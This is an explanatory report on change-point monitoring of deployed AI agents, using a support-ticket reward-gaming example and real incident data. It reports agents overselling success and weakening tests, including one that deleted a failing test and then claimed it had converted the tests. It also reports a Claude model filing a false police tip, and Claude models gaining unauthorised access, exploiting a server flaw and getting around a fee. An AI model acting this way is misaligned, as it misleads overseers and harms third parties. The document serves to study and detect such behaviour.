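| The model has changed for the worse | Return to the earlier version, if it is still available |
| The environment has changed for good | Retrain the agent or change its instructions, then repeat the trial |

The right fallback depends on the cause: last year's agent might help after a faulty model update, but not after the product change.

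On Wednesday evening the support team blocks the reset and sends the affected tickets to engineers. By then the break has lasted three days and left about 600 more customers with a broken product. The detector needed only about 1.2 days of tickets, so most of the harm happened while the team waited for fixes to wear off and investigated the alarm. Faster grading would help more here than a better alarm rule.

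The following week, the team makes a lasting fix by retraining the agent on tickets where the old reset closes the ticket without solving the problem. Reviewers grade those tickets after a day so that the reset no longer earns a reward. The team then repeats the trial and audits 100 of the new agent's tickets. Only 11 are unsolved, so the agent can handle these tickets again. The team restarts the detector at zero, keeps the 10% limit, and excludes the three bad days from the detector's reference period.

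### How often coding agents oversell success

The available records of real agents are much less complete than this example. The measurement by Zhang and the research organisation Transluce is one of the more useful ones because it covers ordinary work. They looked for overselling, which means making misleading claims of success, and monitor evasion, which means weakening tests or reviews without the user's permission. In one session, an agent deleted a failing test that it was supposed to convert, then said that it had converted the tests.

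For each behaviour, Claude Fable drafted a grading guide from a description and annotated sessions, and the researchers checked and rewrote it by hand. A language-model judge then used the guide to decide whether each session contained the behaviour, whether the decision was a close call, and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code to production.

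The severe cases came almost entirely from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions:

| Behaviour | SWE-chat sessions | Transluce's own sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severe monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Overselling looks a lot like closing tickets without solving the problem, but these figures don't show which goal the agents learned or whether their behaviour changed. Given the gap between the two collections, a change in who uses an agent could also move the overall rate even if the agent stayed the same. Different models handled different, non-random sets of sessions, so the data aren't a reliable basis for ranking the models either.

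The rates do give a rough idea of how quickly a change detector could work. If severe overselling doubled from 1.8% to 3.6% of sessions, each session would provide about 0.007 nats of evidence on average. With perfect labels and an ARL of 10,000 sessions, CUSUM would take about 1,300 sessions to detect the rise. A large developer could reach that number quickly, but a small team with a few sessions a day might need about a year.

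### A false police tip

A single harmful act is a different problem from a lasting rise in failures. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), this happened during a test in which Anthropic asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it had seen someone matching the description, although the website gave no description.

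The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the police statement in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police on 7 October. The incident happened in an internal test, not in a customer's deployment. Gaps in the instructions may explain it just as well as a learned proxy does.

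A change detector would have been the wrong tool. In the ticket detector, one unsolved ticket adds only 1.1 nats, so even when unsolved tickets come in a row, it takes nine to trigger an alarm. That delay is acceptable for ordinary failures but not for rare, serious ones. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in a million runs, and the rate rises tenfold. At an ARL of 10,000 runs, the usual formula gives a delay of about 660,000 runs, during which the agent would do serious harm six or seven times.

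A team needs to check such actions one at a time, preferably before they take effect. For example, it could require a person's approval before an agent submits a form to a government website. The quality of this check depends on how many harmful actions it misses and how many harmless ones it blocks. A change detector can then monitor the number of blocked attempts, since a lasting rise may reveal a change in the agent while the check prevents the harm.

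When prevention fails, developers have to search old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but the scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, from January 2026. After finding that set in August, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Four cases among 481 million transcripts would have no noticeable effect on an average failure rate.

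Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action, including the police tip, exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, and getting around a fee to reach data. The company has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can reliably catch such behaviour. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the company is also changing its training. These responses correspond to reduced autonomy and retraining in the table above, but they followed the discovery of individual incidents, not a change-point alarm.

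### Missing data on detection delays

No AI developer appears to have published how long change-point alarms on its deployed agents take to detect a change. The 72 days between the police tip and its discovery are how long one act went unnoticed, and OpenAI's figure of 30 minutes for its coding monitor is how soon the monitor flags misbehaviour in a run. Neither figure measures how soon an alarm would detect a rise in the rate of misbehaviour.

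A developer would need to know three things to publish a useful detection delay: when the change began, when the alarm went off and how often the same detector raises false alarms. It could get this information from past faults with known start dates. If it kept the logs from such a fault, it could replay them through a detector, with the threshold set only from earlier data, and report how many sessions passed between the start of the fault and the alarm.
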